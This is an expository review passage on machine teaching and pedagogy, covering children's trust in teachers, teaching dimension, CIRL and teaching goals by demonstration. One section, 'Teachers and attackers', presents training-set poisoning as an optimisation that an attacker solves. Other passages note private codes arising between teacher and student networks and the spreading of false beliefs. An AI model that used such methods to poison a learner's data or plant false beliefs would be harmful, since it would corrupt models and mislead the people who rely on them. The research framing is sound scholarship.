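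Adults also consider why a teacher left something out. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 adults cartoons about a gadget that could tell the time, report the weather, say hello and beep. A character discovered one, two or all four functions, then taught someone else some or all of what he knew. The adults rated teachers higher for teaching more functions and more useful ones. For the same lesson, they rated a teacher lower if he knew more. Ignorance only partly excused teaching less, since among teachers who taught everything they knew, the adults rated those who taught two functions higher than those who taught one.

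Bass and colleagues model a teacher who weighs the benefit to the learner against the effort of teaching. The teacher gives a set of demonstrations d with probability proportional to exp(αU(d) − C(d)), where U is how useful the resulting knowledge is to the learner, C is the number of demonstrations, and α is the weight the teacher gives to the learner's benefit. An observer can infer α from what the teacher knew and chose to show. With two fitted parameters, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 versions of the story.

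A learner can use the same formula to interpret an omission. Suppose α is 1 and a knowledgeable teacher is deciding whether to show B as well as A. If showing B would add 3 to U, the teacher shows it 88% of the time, and a learner who sees only A gives "only A" a probability of 0.89. If showing B would add only 0.5, the teacher shows it 38% of the time, and that probability is 0.62. An omission is therefore better evidence against a valuable function than against a trivial one. A good teacher also doesn't have to show everything. In another study, reported by MIT News, Gweon and Schulz found that children prefer teachers who skip what the children already know or could work out.

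In these studies, the people judging the teacher already knew what the toy or gadget could do. A learner who doesn't know has to work out the facts and the teacher's reliability together. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model this for a child who hears someone name an object:

P(t, K, H | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | t, K, H) × P(t) × P(K) × P(H)

Here ℓ is the name the speaker gives, t is the true name, K is whether the speaker knows it, and H is whether the speaker wants to help or mislead. The speaker's belief about the name is correct if they know it and random otherwise. A helpful speaker favours names that would lead the child to share that belief, and an unhelpful speaker favours names that would not.

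In a simplified version with four possible names, a helpful speaker always gives the name they believe is correct, and an unhelpful one picks one of the other three at random. Suppose the child starts with a probability of 0.6 that the speaker is knowledgeable and 0.6 that the speaker is helpful. If the speaker calls a ball a "ball", these probabilities rise to 0.78 and 0.91. If the speaker calls it a "shoe", they fall to 0.44 and 0.33. The child now has good reason to distrust the speaker but can't tell whether the speaker is ignorant, unhelpful or both. The probability is 0.44 that the speaker knows the name and is misleading the child, 0.33 that the speaker is helpful but ignorant, and 0.22 that the speaker is both ignorant and unhelpful.

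The starting values of 0.6 best fitted four-year-olds' behaviour. Across four earlier experiments, the model's predictions correlated with four-year-olds' choices at 0.82. The model predicts the children's preference for speakers who have been accurate before and for names that most speakers agree on. In one of the experiments, by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. After hearing that the puppet was a "big liar", four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, but three-year-olds still trusted the puppet.

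Shafto and colleagues' 2012 model can reproduce this difference by assuming that three-year-olds start with a stronger expectation that people are helpful, set at 0.9. Before fitting that value, they also made the younger children's expectations harder to change in the model, so the fit is not an independent test of the explanation. They acknowledge that three-year-olds may simply not understand the word "liar". In a 2017 follow-up with a wider range of ages, Eaves and Shafto again found that children's reasoning about intent developed clearly with age, while their reasoning about knowledge hardly changed. The 2012 model assumes that deceivers always try to mislead and does not cover those who sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive.

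### Whether exploring less is a mistake

The children in the museum explored less when a knowledgeable adult seemed to have finished a lesson meant for someone like them, and more when the adult was ignorant, had to leave or was teaching a parent. They reasonably assumed that such a lesson covered everything, but they were wrong because the experimenter deliberately held back three of the four functions. A teacher with enough time would have shown all four, and the children would have learned more functions than any group in the experiment discovered alone. Whether children generally trust teachers too much depends on how often real teachers leave out things that matter, which these experiments did not measure.

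Even an excellent teacher can discourage a learner from finding something new, because the teacher can't demonstrate a function that nobody has discovered. Suppose a child thinks an untried button has a 30% chance of doing something the teacher would know about and a 5% chance of doing something unknown to everyone, and will try it if the total chance is above 10%. Before the lesson, the child would press the button. After a complete lesson that doesn't mention it, only the 5% remains, and the child leaves it alone. This can be a sensible way to save effort, but it also means the child won't discover the button's unknown function, if it has one.

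Bonawitz and colleagues therefore think that whether instruction is worth its drawbacks depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely the child is to discover things alone. In *Don't show, don't tell?*, Schulz, one of the researchers, told MIT News that it would make no sense to learn reading, calculus or driving by exploration. In less well-explored subjects, a teacher could let children investigate first, or tell them there may be more to find. If a teacher says "A turns on the light, but I haven't shown you everything I know about B", the child can learn what A does without concluding that B does nothing.

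## Machine teaching: the smallest data set that produces a target belief

In the experiments with children, an adult gave a demonstration and researchers then measured what the children concluded. Machine teaching, a branch of computer science, works backwards from the conclusion. The teacher knows how a learner turns data into beliefs, picks a target belief, and searches for the smallest data set that will produce it. In most of this work the learner is naive and takes the data at face value.

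### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Suppose a learner has to find a threshold on a line from 0 to 1, where points below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of getting the data. If n labelled points arrive at random, the gap between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one is of the order of 1/n, so finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 points. A learner that can choose which points to have labelled needs about ten, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining interval and halve its uncertainty each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two points, one just below it and one just above, however precise the answer has to be.

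Goldman and Kearns introduced the standard measure of this advantage in 1995. A teaching set for a hypothesis is a set of labelled examples that fits that hypothesis and no other. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class of hypotheses is the largest among its members. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and eleven possible thresholds, from 1 to 11. To teach the threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive. The threshold 11 takes one example, because only this threshold makes 10 negative, and the threshold 1 takes one because only it makes 1 positive. All the others take two, so the class has a teaching dimension of 2.

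On the two-button device, a demonstration of B is a teaching set for h2 (A and B both work), so h2 has a teaching dimension of 1. The teaching dimension of h1 (only A works) depends on what the teacher can show. If the teacher can press B to show that it does nothing, it is also 1. If the teacher can only demonstrate working functions, h1 has no teaching set and its teaching dimension is infinite, because every demonstration that fits h1 also fits h2. A trusting learner can still reach h1 by asking why the teacher left B out, but a naive learner can't.

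The teaching dimension is also infinite for a threshold on a continuous line, since infinitely many thresholds fit between any two points. Liu and Zhu point out that this is misleading for most modern learning programs, which pick one of the hypotheses that fit the data. A support vector machine, for example, puts the boundary midway between the closest examples on opposite sides, so two points at equal distances on either side of the threshold teach it the exact value.

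The size of a teaching set also depends on what counts as success. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives strings from an unknown language and must produce new strings in that language. Li and colleagues had shown that one well-chosen example is enough for this if the possible languages can be listed one by one. Mansouri and colleagues prove that the learner may need arbitrarily more examples if it must also settle on a fixed set of outputs, and arbitrarily more again if it must be able to certify that its output is valid.

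### Choosing a lesson by optimisation

Counting examples is only one way to measure what a lesson costs, and a teacher may be content with a learner who is nearly right. Zhu and colleagues give a more general formulation with two levels:

minimise over D: TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D)

subject to: θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the training data and θ̂ is the model the learner arrives at. The second line is the learner's own problem, which the teacher can influence only by changing D. In the first line, the teaching risk is how dissatisfied the teacher is with the result, often measured as the distance between θ̂ and a target model θ\*. The number η sets how much weight the cost of the lesson gets. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the cost is the number of examples, and the risk is zero if the target is the only hypothesis left and infinite otherwise. The data can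 also be demonstrations of a task, with a reward function as the target. Finding the best D is hard in general, because the teacher has to predict what the learner would conclude from each of a vast number of possible data sets.

Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, applies this approach to learners who follow Bayes' rule. The risk is the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the learner gives to the target, so it falls as the learner becomes more confident of the target. On the device, suppose only A works, the priors are equal, and the learner assumes strong sampling. After n demonstrations of A, the learner's belief in h1 is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1). If each demonstration costs 0.1, the totals are:

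| Demonstrations of A | Belief in h1 | Risk | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.2 | 0.423 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.118 | 0.3 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.061 | 0.4 | 0.461 |

The best lesson is to press A three times. If each demonstration carried a penalty of 0.3, it would be best to give no demonstrations. Zhu finds that giving no examples is also best for other learners when the penalty per example is high or when a short lesson would barely change the learner's belief.

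In one of Zhu's examples, the teacher takes account of the learner's prior beliefs. The learner has to estimate how often three outcomes occur, such as drawing each colour from a bag of balls that is 10% red, 30% yellow and 60% blue. It starts with weights of 6, 3 and 1 for these colours, so it expects 60% red, 30% yellow and 10% blue, and each ball it sees adds 1 to the weight of that colour. With a penalty of 0.3 for each ball shown, the best lesson that Zhu's algorithm finds has no red balls, two yellow and eight blue.

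A representative sample of ten would have one red, three yellow and six blue, but it would leave the learner expecting 35% red and 35% blue. The chosen set leaves the learner expecting 30% and 45%, which is closer to the truth, and makes the learner's probability density at the true proportions about six times as high as the representative sample would. The total of risk and cost is 2.65 for the chosen set and 4.51 for the representative one. If showing more balls added no cost, the teacher would show thousands in almost the right proportions and outweigh the learner's prior. The chosen set works only for this learner. Someone with no prior view who took the ten balls for a random sample would conclude that the bag probably held few red balls or none.

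A teacher sometimes does best with a false example. Suppose a learner estimates the slope of a line through the origin and pulls its estimate towards zero to guard against wild guesses. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the learner's estimate from a single point (x, y) is xy/(x² + 1). If the true slope is 1, the point (1, 1) lies on the line but leads the learner to a slope of 1/2, and it takes 99 copies of that point to bring the estimate to 0.99. The point (1, 2) does not lie on the line, but a single copy leads the learner to exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who must label examples correctly "honest" and one who may attach any label "lying", and they note that lying may raise ethical questions in education.

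The teacher also has to know the learner's formula to choose the false point. If the formula has a 2 where the teacher expects a 1, the point (1, 2) leads the learner to a slope of 2/3. A teacher who is unsure of the formula can show the learner a few examples, ask it for a prediction, and work out from the answer how it learns.

### Private codes

In these examples, the learner's method is fixed before the teacher chooses the data. If the teacher and learner can agree on a method, teaching becomes trivial. They number all the hypotheses and all the possible examples, and the teacher conveys the seventh hypothesis by showing the seventh example, whatever its label. Every hypothesis then has a teaching dimension of 1. Computer scientists call this collusion, or a coding trick.

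In 1996 Goldman and Mathias proposed a rule against prearranged codes between teacher and learner. The learner must still reach the target if someone adds more correctly labelled examples to the lesson. Suppose the target is a whole-number threshold from 1 to 10, and the teacher and learner agree that the number shown is 11 minus the threshold. The teacher shows 8 for the threshold 3 and 7 for the threshold 4. Both numbers are positive under both thresholds, so a bystander could add 7 to the first lesson or 8 to the second. The learner would see the same two examples either way and couldn't tell which threshold the teacher meant, so the rule forbids this code.

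Now suppose they agree that the teacher will show the threshold itself. To convey 3, the teacher shows that 3 is positive. A bystander may add that 7 is positive or that 2 is negative, but a learner who picks the lowest positive number still answers 3. This convention satisfies the rule, even though it needs one example where a naive learner would need two. A trusting learner's inference from A to "only A" also satisfies it, because if B doesn't work, nobody can add an example of B working. Zhu nevertheless counts a similar one-example lesson as collusion, and Zhu and colleagues report that the field has no generally accepted definition of collusion.

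Neural networks can develop private codes without anyone intending it. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained teacher networks to give examples of a concept and student networks to work out the concept from them. In joint training, both networks changed together to reduce the student's errors, so a picture of a giraffe could come to mean "dog". In separate training, the student first learned from random examples of each concept. The researchers then froze the student and trained the teacher to choose the best examples for it.

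In one task the pictures varied in size, colour, shape and border, and a concept could be "red" or "red circles". A sensible way to teach "red" is to show a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, since they share only their colour. The separately trained teacher chose pairs that shared only the required properties 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for the jointly trained teacher. In another task, the sensible way to teach "ape" was to show two species whose closest shared category is "ape", such as an orangutan and a siamang. The separately trained teacher always did this, and the jointly trained one did it at most 20% of the time. When the concept was a rectangle, the separately trained teacher gave points near opposite corners, much as people do.

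Freezing the student seems to be what made the teacher's examples easier to interpret. When Milli and colleagues first trained the student on random examples but then let both networks change together, the teacher's examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start.

The separately trained teacher's examples also helped people, but not by much. In the picture task, 40 people who saw them classified 76% of new pictures correctly, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random examples. In a harder task, where each concept was a category of lines with two typical lengths, people learned 18% of the concepts from the teacher's examples and 8% from random ones. Many seem to have assumed that each category had a single typical length, an assumption the student network had learned not to make. Milli and colleagues did not test people on the jointly trained teacher's examples.

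A private code passes on a conclusion without evidence for it. A picture of a giraffe contains no information about dogs, so a student that answers "dog" is relying entirely on its arrangement with the teacher and cannot tell if the teacher is wrong. By contrast, a large red square and a small red circle support the conclusion "red" for anyone who believes that both belong to the concept being taught. Learning that a blue square also belongs would count against that conclusion.

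Many lessons fall between these extremes. When a trusting learner concludes "only A" from a demonstration of A, the conclusion rests partly on the demonstration and partly on the teacher's habits. The two-level formula gives the same score to a code and to good evidence if they produce the same model with the same teaching effort. Fixing the learner in advance prevents a prearranged code, but it doesn't ensure that the learner gets good grounds for its belief. The point (1, 2), for example, produces the right slope only because of a quirk in how the learner makes estimates.

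### Teachers and attackers

The formula does not require the target model to be true. Suppose both buttons on the device work, but the sender wants the learner to believe that only A does. The target is now h1, the learner is the same, and each press of A still carries a penalty of 0.1. Every number in the table of demonstrations is unchanged, so the sender's best choice is again to press A three times. A sender who wants to hide the tune is solving the same problem as an honest teacher with a one-function device. Whether B works affects the calculation only by limiting what the sender can show.

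Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, use this equivalence to study training-set poisoning. In such an attack, someone alters the data that a program learns from so that the resulting model serves the attacker. The target might be a spam filter that lets certain spam through. If D₀ is the original data and D the altered data, the attacker's problem is:

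minimise over D: AttackerRisk(θ̂) + AttackerEffort(D, D₀)

subject to: θ̂ = the model the learner gets from D

The attacker's risk can measure how far the learned model is from the one the attacker wants, just as a teacher's risk can measure how far it is from the truth. Mei and Zhu describe a "direct mapping from teacher to attacker". Zhu and colleagues likewise treat poisoning as a special case of machine teaching, and suggest that defenders could use the same calculations to predict which training data an attacker would most likely alter.

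The effort term measures how much the attacker changes the data. An attacker has reason to keep changes small, because small changes are harder to detect, but someone repairing a faulty data set could also want to change as little as possible. False labels don't identify an attacker either, since a well-meaning teacher may use them to correct for a learner's quirks, while the sender who hides the tune shows nothing false. Zhu and colleagues place applications on a scale from "angelic" to "adversarial" according to the teacher's intention, which the formula represents only through the choice of target and costs.

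### Learners with limited memory

People forget and get confused, so the best lesson for a person may differ from the best lesson for a program. Patil, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014) by having people sort lines into two categories by length. Short lines usually belonged to one category and long lines to the other, but a line near the middle could belong to either.

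The researchers used a model in which people classify a new line by comparing it with examples they remember. Let S₁ be the line's total similarity to the remembered examples of category 1, S₀ its total similarity to those of category 0, and b a constant for irrelevant memories. Then:

P(category 1) = (b + S₁)^γ / [(b + S₁)^γ + (b + S₀)^γ]

The exponent γ represents memory capacity. Suppose b + S₁ is 20% larger than b + S₀. With γ at 4.8, the value fitted to people in an earlier experiment, the model chooses category 1 about 71% of the time. When γ is ten times as high, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. A learner with limited capacity retrieves only a few memories before deciding, and some of them may be from the wrong category.

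Patil and colleagues compared four training sets of 20 lines. One was a random sample. In the other three, every line had the label that was more likely for its length, and the lines were either bunched far from the boundary, spread out, or bunched close to the boundary. The model made these proportions of errors on new lines:

| Training set | Limited memory | Nearly unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
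| Bunched far from the boundary | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Spread out | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| Bunched near the boundary | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| Random sample | 0.332 | 0.262 |

Because the categories overlap, no learner can do better than 0.216. A learner with nearly unlimited memory reaches this limit with any of the three designed sets. For a learner with limited memory, the set bunched near the boundary is worse than a random sample, because lines from the two categories are so similar that the learner confuses them. A teacher who overestimates a learner's memory can therefore get worse results than one who picks examples at random.

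Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people on one set each and tested them on 60 lines. As the model predicted, people did best with the training set designed for limited memory. This set misrepresents the categories by leaving out the ambiguous lines, which makes the rule look clear-cut. It improves people's decisions but doesn't let them learn how uncertain the borderline cases are. That could matter when classifying mammograms as normal or cancerous, one of the tasks Patil and colleagues mention. Whether a distortion that helps the learner can still be manipulation depends on what makes influence illegitimate.

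### Learners who misjudge examples

A learner may remember every example and still make mistakes about what each one rules out. A student who wrongly believes 27 is prime will think 27 fits the hypothesis "prime numbers". *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) gives each pair of hypothesis and example its own probability of such a mistake. To show that the concept is not "prime numbers", a teacher should then pick a number the learner is unlikely to get wrong, such as 13, and say that it doesn't belong to the concept.

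In one of their cases, the learner has to choose between two hypotheses, and a perfect reasoner could identify the right one from either of two examples. For each hypothesis, the learner misjudges the first example 10% of the time and the second 20% of the time. It picks the right hypothesis only if it judges the example correctly for both, so its probability of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the first example alone and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the second alone.

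The effect of showing both examples depends on how the learner treats apparent conflicts. If it discards a hypothesis at the first conflict, its chance of being left with only the right one falls to about 0.71, because each new example may lead it to reject the right one by mistake. If it counts how many examples seem to fit each hypothesis and picks the one with more, its chance of picking the right one rises to about 0.89. Telle and colleagues prove that extra examples never hurt a learner that counts in this way, if it is right more than half the time and its errors on an example are equally likely for every hypothesis.

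They also tested a language model, GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning effort set to the minimum. The hypotheses were "multiples of 5", "of 7", "of 11", "of 13" and "of 17". They first asked the model 20 times whether each of these five numbers divided each number up to 1,000, and recorded how often it was wrong. They then gave it a number divisible by only one of the five and asked 100 times which one. For numbers that the model had rarely misjudged, its error rate was often 0% and always below 10%. A teacher who ignored these misjudgements could choose a number for which the model's error rate was above 50%, and in some cases 100%.

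This first test is weak evidence about learning from examples, because finding which of five numbers divides another is almost the same task as checking each division. In a second test, which used pairs of numbers, the model had to find the one divisor that divided the first number but not the second. Misjudgements were still linked to failure, but less strongly. Telle and colleagues chose a small model because stronger ones made almost no mistakes on these divisions, so this kind of error would matter in teaching a stronger model only if the material were harder.

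### Learners who lack the prerequisites

Some lessons fail because the learner can't make sense of them. Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, models a learner who can use a lesson about a concept only after acquiring its prerequisites. Until then, every explanation of the concept has the same effect as noise, so rephrasing it doesn't help. Suppose a child can count, which is enough to start learning addition, but must understand addition before rows and columns of objects, and both of those before multiplication. The child needs three lessons to reach multiplication and has no chance of reaching it with only two.

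This threshold affects how a teacher should divide limited time. If the teacher splits 20 lessons equally among ten such children, each gets two and nobody learns multiplication. If the teacher instead gives three lessons each to six of the children, all six learn it.

Teaching a group is harder if its members need different sequences of lessons. A second child might understand rows and columns first and need them to understand addition. Each child could learn multiplication in three lessons if taught alone, but a shared course needs four, for example addition, rows and columns, addition again, and multiplication. Taşkesen proves that a shared course can require many more extra lessons than this. For any number k of learner types, there are cases in which each type needs only L lessons if taught alone but a shared course needs k(L − 1) + 1. For ten types that each need three lessons, the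 shared course needs 21.

These results are proofs about an idealised learner, and Taşkesen does not test them on people. The model leaves out partial understanding and forgetting, and it assumes that one lesson is always enough once the learner has the prerequisites. For real learners the threshold is probably less sharp, since a good explanation can often supply a missing prerequisite.

Taşkesen notes that a concept in the model may be either a true theorem or a widespread misconception. The same limits therefore apply to someone who wants to spread a false belief. That person may first have to teach the learner several true things.

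## Teaching a goal by demonstration

A teacher may want to pass on a goal instead of a fact, but doing a task well is often a poor way to show its goal. In *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 conference paper, Ho and colleagues give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who only wants dinner works efficiently, and an onlooker may not notice the hand-washing. A cook teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees it, which conveys that raw chicken should not touch the other food.

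Someone acting efficiently does only what the present situation requires, and several goals may require the same action. In the earlier IRL example, a user who liked the light and the tune equally might press A, get what she wanted, and unintentionally mislead the observer, who would then lean towards "she only wants the light".

A literal demonstrator simply does the task well, as this user did. A pedagogic demonstrator acts so as to reveal the goal.

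### From doing to showing

Ho and colleagues' 2016 model builds the pedagogic demonstrator in three steps. The first step uses the exp(Q/λ) rule to work out how a literal demonstrator would behave under each candidate reward function R. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions gives P_doing(j | R), the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions, or trajectory, j. The second step is an observer who applies Bayes' rule to what the literal demonstrator does:

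P_observing(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) × P(R) / Σ P_doing(j | R′) × P(R′)

In the third step, the pedagogic demonstrator favours trajectories that would lead this observer to the true reward function:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

This is pedagogical sampling with trajectories in place of examples. On the device, with λ close to 0, the user who likes both functions knows that the observer's belief in the truth would be 1/3 if she pressed A and 1 if she pressed B. With α at 1, she therefore presses B three times out of four. This raises the observer's average belief in the truth from 2/3 to 5/6, and the user loses nothing, since she likes the tune just as much.

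Ho and colleagues tested the model on 60 people, who moved through a small grid with three possible goals. They told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and paid them based on how well the partner did. People could reach one of the goals by going up and then right or by going right and then up, but going right first looked like heading for a different goal in the lower right corner.

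For the two goals where the model predicted that the route would matter, people who were showing took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

A second experiment, with another 60 recruits, used coloured tiles. Reaching a yellow tile earned points and ended the round, and white tiles were safe. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or lose the player two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People in the showing group knew that a partner would have to apply the lesson to a different grid.

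The doing group took short routes. The showing group made detours through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the doing group. Both groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps over safe tiles did not reduce the score. The experiment therefore does not show how much people would give up to teach.

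Ho and colleagues then gave the trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm. It recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing, whether the trajectories came from people or from the models. The algorithm needed no changes, because the pedagogic demonstrator plans for an observer who assumes the demonstrator is just doing the task.

### Trading reward for information

The 2016 formula for showing has no term for the demonstrator's own reward, so it can make odd predictions. Suppose a user wants only the light, and λ is 1. She presses A 73% of the time when doing, but at α = 1 the formula predicts that she presses it only 63% of the time when showing.

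Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, corrected this by giving the demonstrator two sources of reward at each step:

showing reward = task reward + κ × increase in the observer's belief in the truth

The number κ measures how much the demonstrator cares about informing the observer. Suppose the user values the light at 1 and the tune at 0.8, while the observer thinks she may value only the light. With λ at 1, the observer is 43% sure that she likes the tune too if she presses A, and 63% sure if she presses B. Pressing B earns her 0.2 less reward than pressing A, so it is worth doing if κ is above about 1.

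The demonstrator in this model plans ahead while keeping track of the observer's changing belief. This explains why people loop back to the same tile, since a second visit can give the observer new information. In the 2018 study, new people also viewed the 464 trajectories from the coloured-tile experiment and judged which colours were safe. Trajectories from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, while telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to inform them multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

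Teachers in these experiments lost almost nothing by teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, added a task in which teaching was risky. Green tiles could throw a player over the next tile, and a partner had to learn whether they were strong (worked three times in four) or weak (one time in four). A player who landed on a red tile lost 10 points.

Among the 80 demonstrators, those who were showing jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. Such a jump is informative even when it fails, because few people would try it if they thought the tile was weak. But observers learn from it only if they think about what the demonstrator expected, and a version of the model without such an observer did not predict the risky jumps. Among 320 other people who watched the demonstrations, seeing one from the showing group more than doubled the odds of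 a correct answer.

### When human and robot share a goal

The researchers have to choose κ, the value of informing the observer, but in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) this value follows from the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the human knows. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both.

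In CIRL, the robot shares the human's reward rather than copying it, so a robot that watches someone make coffee tries to get coffee for that person. If it adopted the person's reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, a coordinator who sees what both players see but not θ. The coordinator gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, and tells the robot what to do. This problem has one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ, so 100 world states and 8 possible values of θ give 800 hidden states. The players can act optimally using only the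 state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ.

Problems of this kind, called partially observable Markov decision processes, can still be very hard to solve. A real human and robot also have no coordinator to decide in advance what each action means.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that an expert demonstration, which earns the most immediate reward, is not always the best. A human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot does best by acting as if θ equaled its mean under the robot's belief.

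A literal demonstrator makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2. A robot that expects this will conclude that θ averages 1/4 and make 90 staples. At θ = 0.49, that is a poor result, because the human likes the two items almost equally and would get more value from 50 of each:

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
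| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. In general, making two staples yields a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ), and making one of each yields 1 + 50. The totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the limit for paperclips is 51/92, or about 0.554. The human should make one of each whenever θ lies between these limits, whereas a literal demonstrator would do so only at exactly 1/2.

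The robot's belief may be false even when the lesson works. If the robot takes the human for a literal demonstrator, it concludes from one of each that θ is exactly 1/2. If θ is actually 0.49, that belief is wrong, but the robot still makes what the human wants. A robot that expects to be taught concludes only that θ lies between the two limits, and makes the same choice.

The advantage of teaching is small in this example. Expert demonstrations lead to an average total of 69 over all values of θ, and teaching adds about 0.27. Teaching matters more when a demonstrator has several things to convey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a grid with two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. An instructive demonstrator visited both, giving up some reward to make its trajectory more representative of the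 reward function. In tests on 500 random reward functions, robots using IRL learned better from instructive demonstrations than from expert ones on every measure.

These robots learned best when they modelled the human as good at the task but not perfect. A robot that models the human's behaviour as random learns nothing from it, while one that models it as perfect has trouble telling apart the many reward functions that share the same best trajectory.

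### The fewest demonstrations

Research on machine teaching examines how few demonstrations are enough to teach a goal. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set that leads an IRL learner to behave as well as the teacher, or nearly as well. The learner doesn't have to find the teacher's exact reward function, since many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. They call the set of reward functions that make a policy optimal that policy's behavioural equivalence class.

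They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as w₁ for light and w₂ for a tune. Each action in an optimal demonstration then rules out some weights. Pressing A shows that w₁ is at least as large as w₂, and pressing B shows the reverse. In general, if μₐ and μ_b are the expected totals of each feature after taking actions a and b, then choosing a over b shows that:

w · (μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0

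Two optimal demonstrations can differ in how much they reveal. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, an agent walks to the corner of a six-square grid that has one grey square. From one starting point, there are equally short routes through the grey square and around it, so going around shows only that grey is no better than white. From the top right corner, the shortest route crosses the grey square, so an agent that takes a longer route to avoid it shows that grey is worse.

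Their algorithm lists the constraints that define the teacher's equivalence class and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most constraints not yet covered. On 20 random grids with eight features, it chose an average of 17 state-action pairs in about a second, and the learner then acted wrongly in 0.7% of states. The most careful version of Cakmak and Lopes's earlier method, from 2012, chose about 8 pairs in nearly three hours, and the learner then acted wrongly in 19% of states.

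The earlier method stopped too soon because it measured uncertainty by the volume of the region of weights still possible. Suppose a user presses both A and B, which shows that w₁ and w₂ are equal. The remaining weights lie on a line, which has no area, so the method measures zero uncertainty and stops. If the device had a third function, the method would stop in the same way without having learned anything about that function.

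Between 2019 and 2022, other researchers developed teachers that adapt their demonstrations to the learner's progress, but mostly within a single environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose a device allows only one press. Someone who likes the light twice as much as the tune and someone who likes it ten times as much will both press A. On a second device, where B plays the tune five times, the first person will press B and the second will still press A. The paper's algorithm therefore first chooses informative environments, then the feedback to give in each. Learners taught this way did better in new environments than learners who received the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

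Larian and colleagues also compare demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one shows that the chosen actions are at least as good as all the alternatives. Ranking one trajectory above another gives only one constraint. With unlimited feedback, however, these comparisons narrowed down the reward most, because they can cover any two trajectories, including bad ones an expert would never demonstrate.

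### When the learner sees different features

All these methods assume that the learner can recognise the features that matter to the teacher. A human driver may slow down because a child looks about to run into the road, but a car learning from the driver has only distance sensors and cameras. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied what can go wrong in such cases.

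In their example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to visit that cell as often as the teacher does. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step in the long run. Going left and alternating between the first two cells looks the same to this learner, but earns an average of −0.75.

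The teacher can improve the learner's worst case by demonstrating a worse policy. If she goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, she earns an average of only 0.25. But the learner's only other way to match this demonstration is to alternate between the second and third cells, which earns −0.25.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk:

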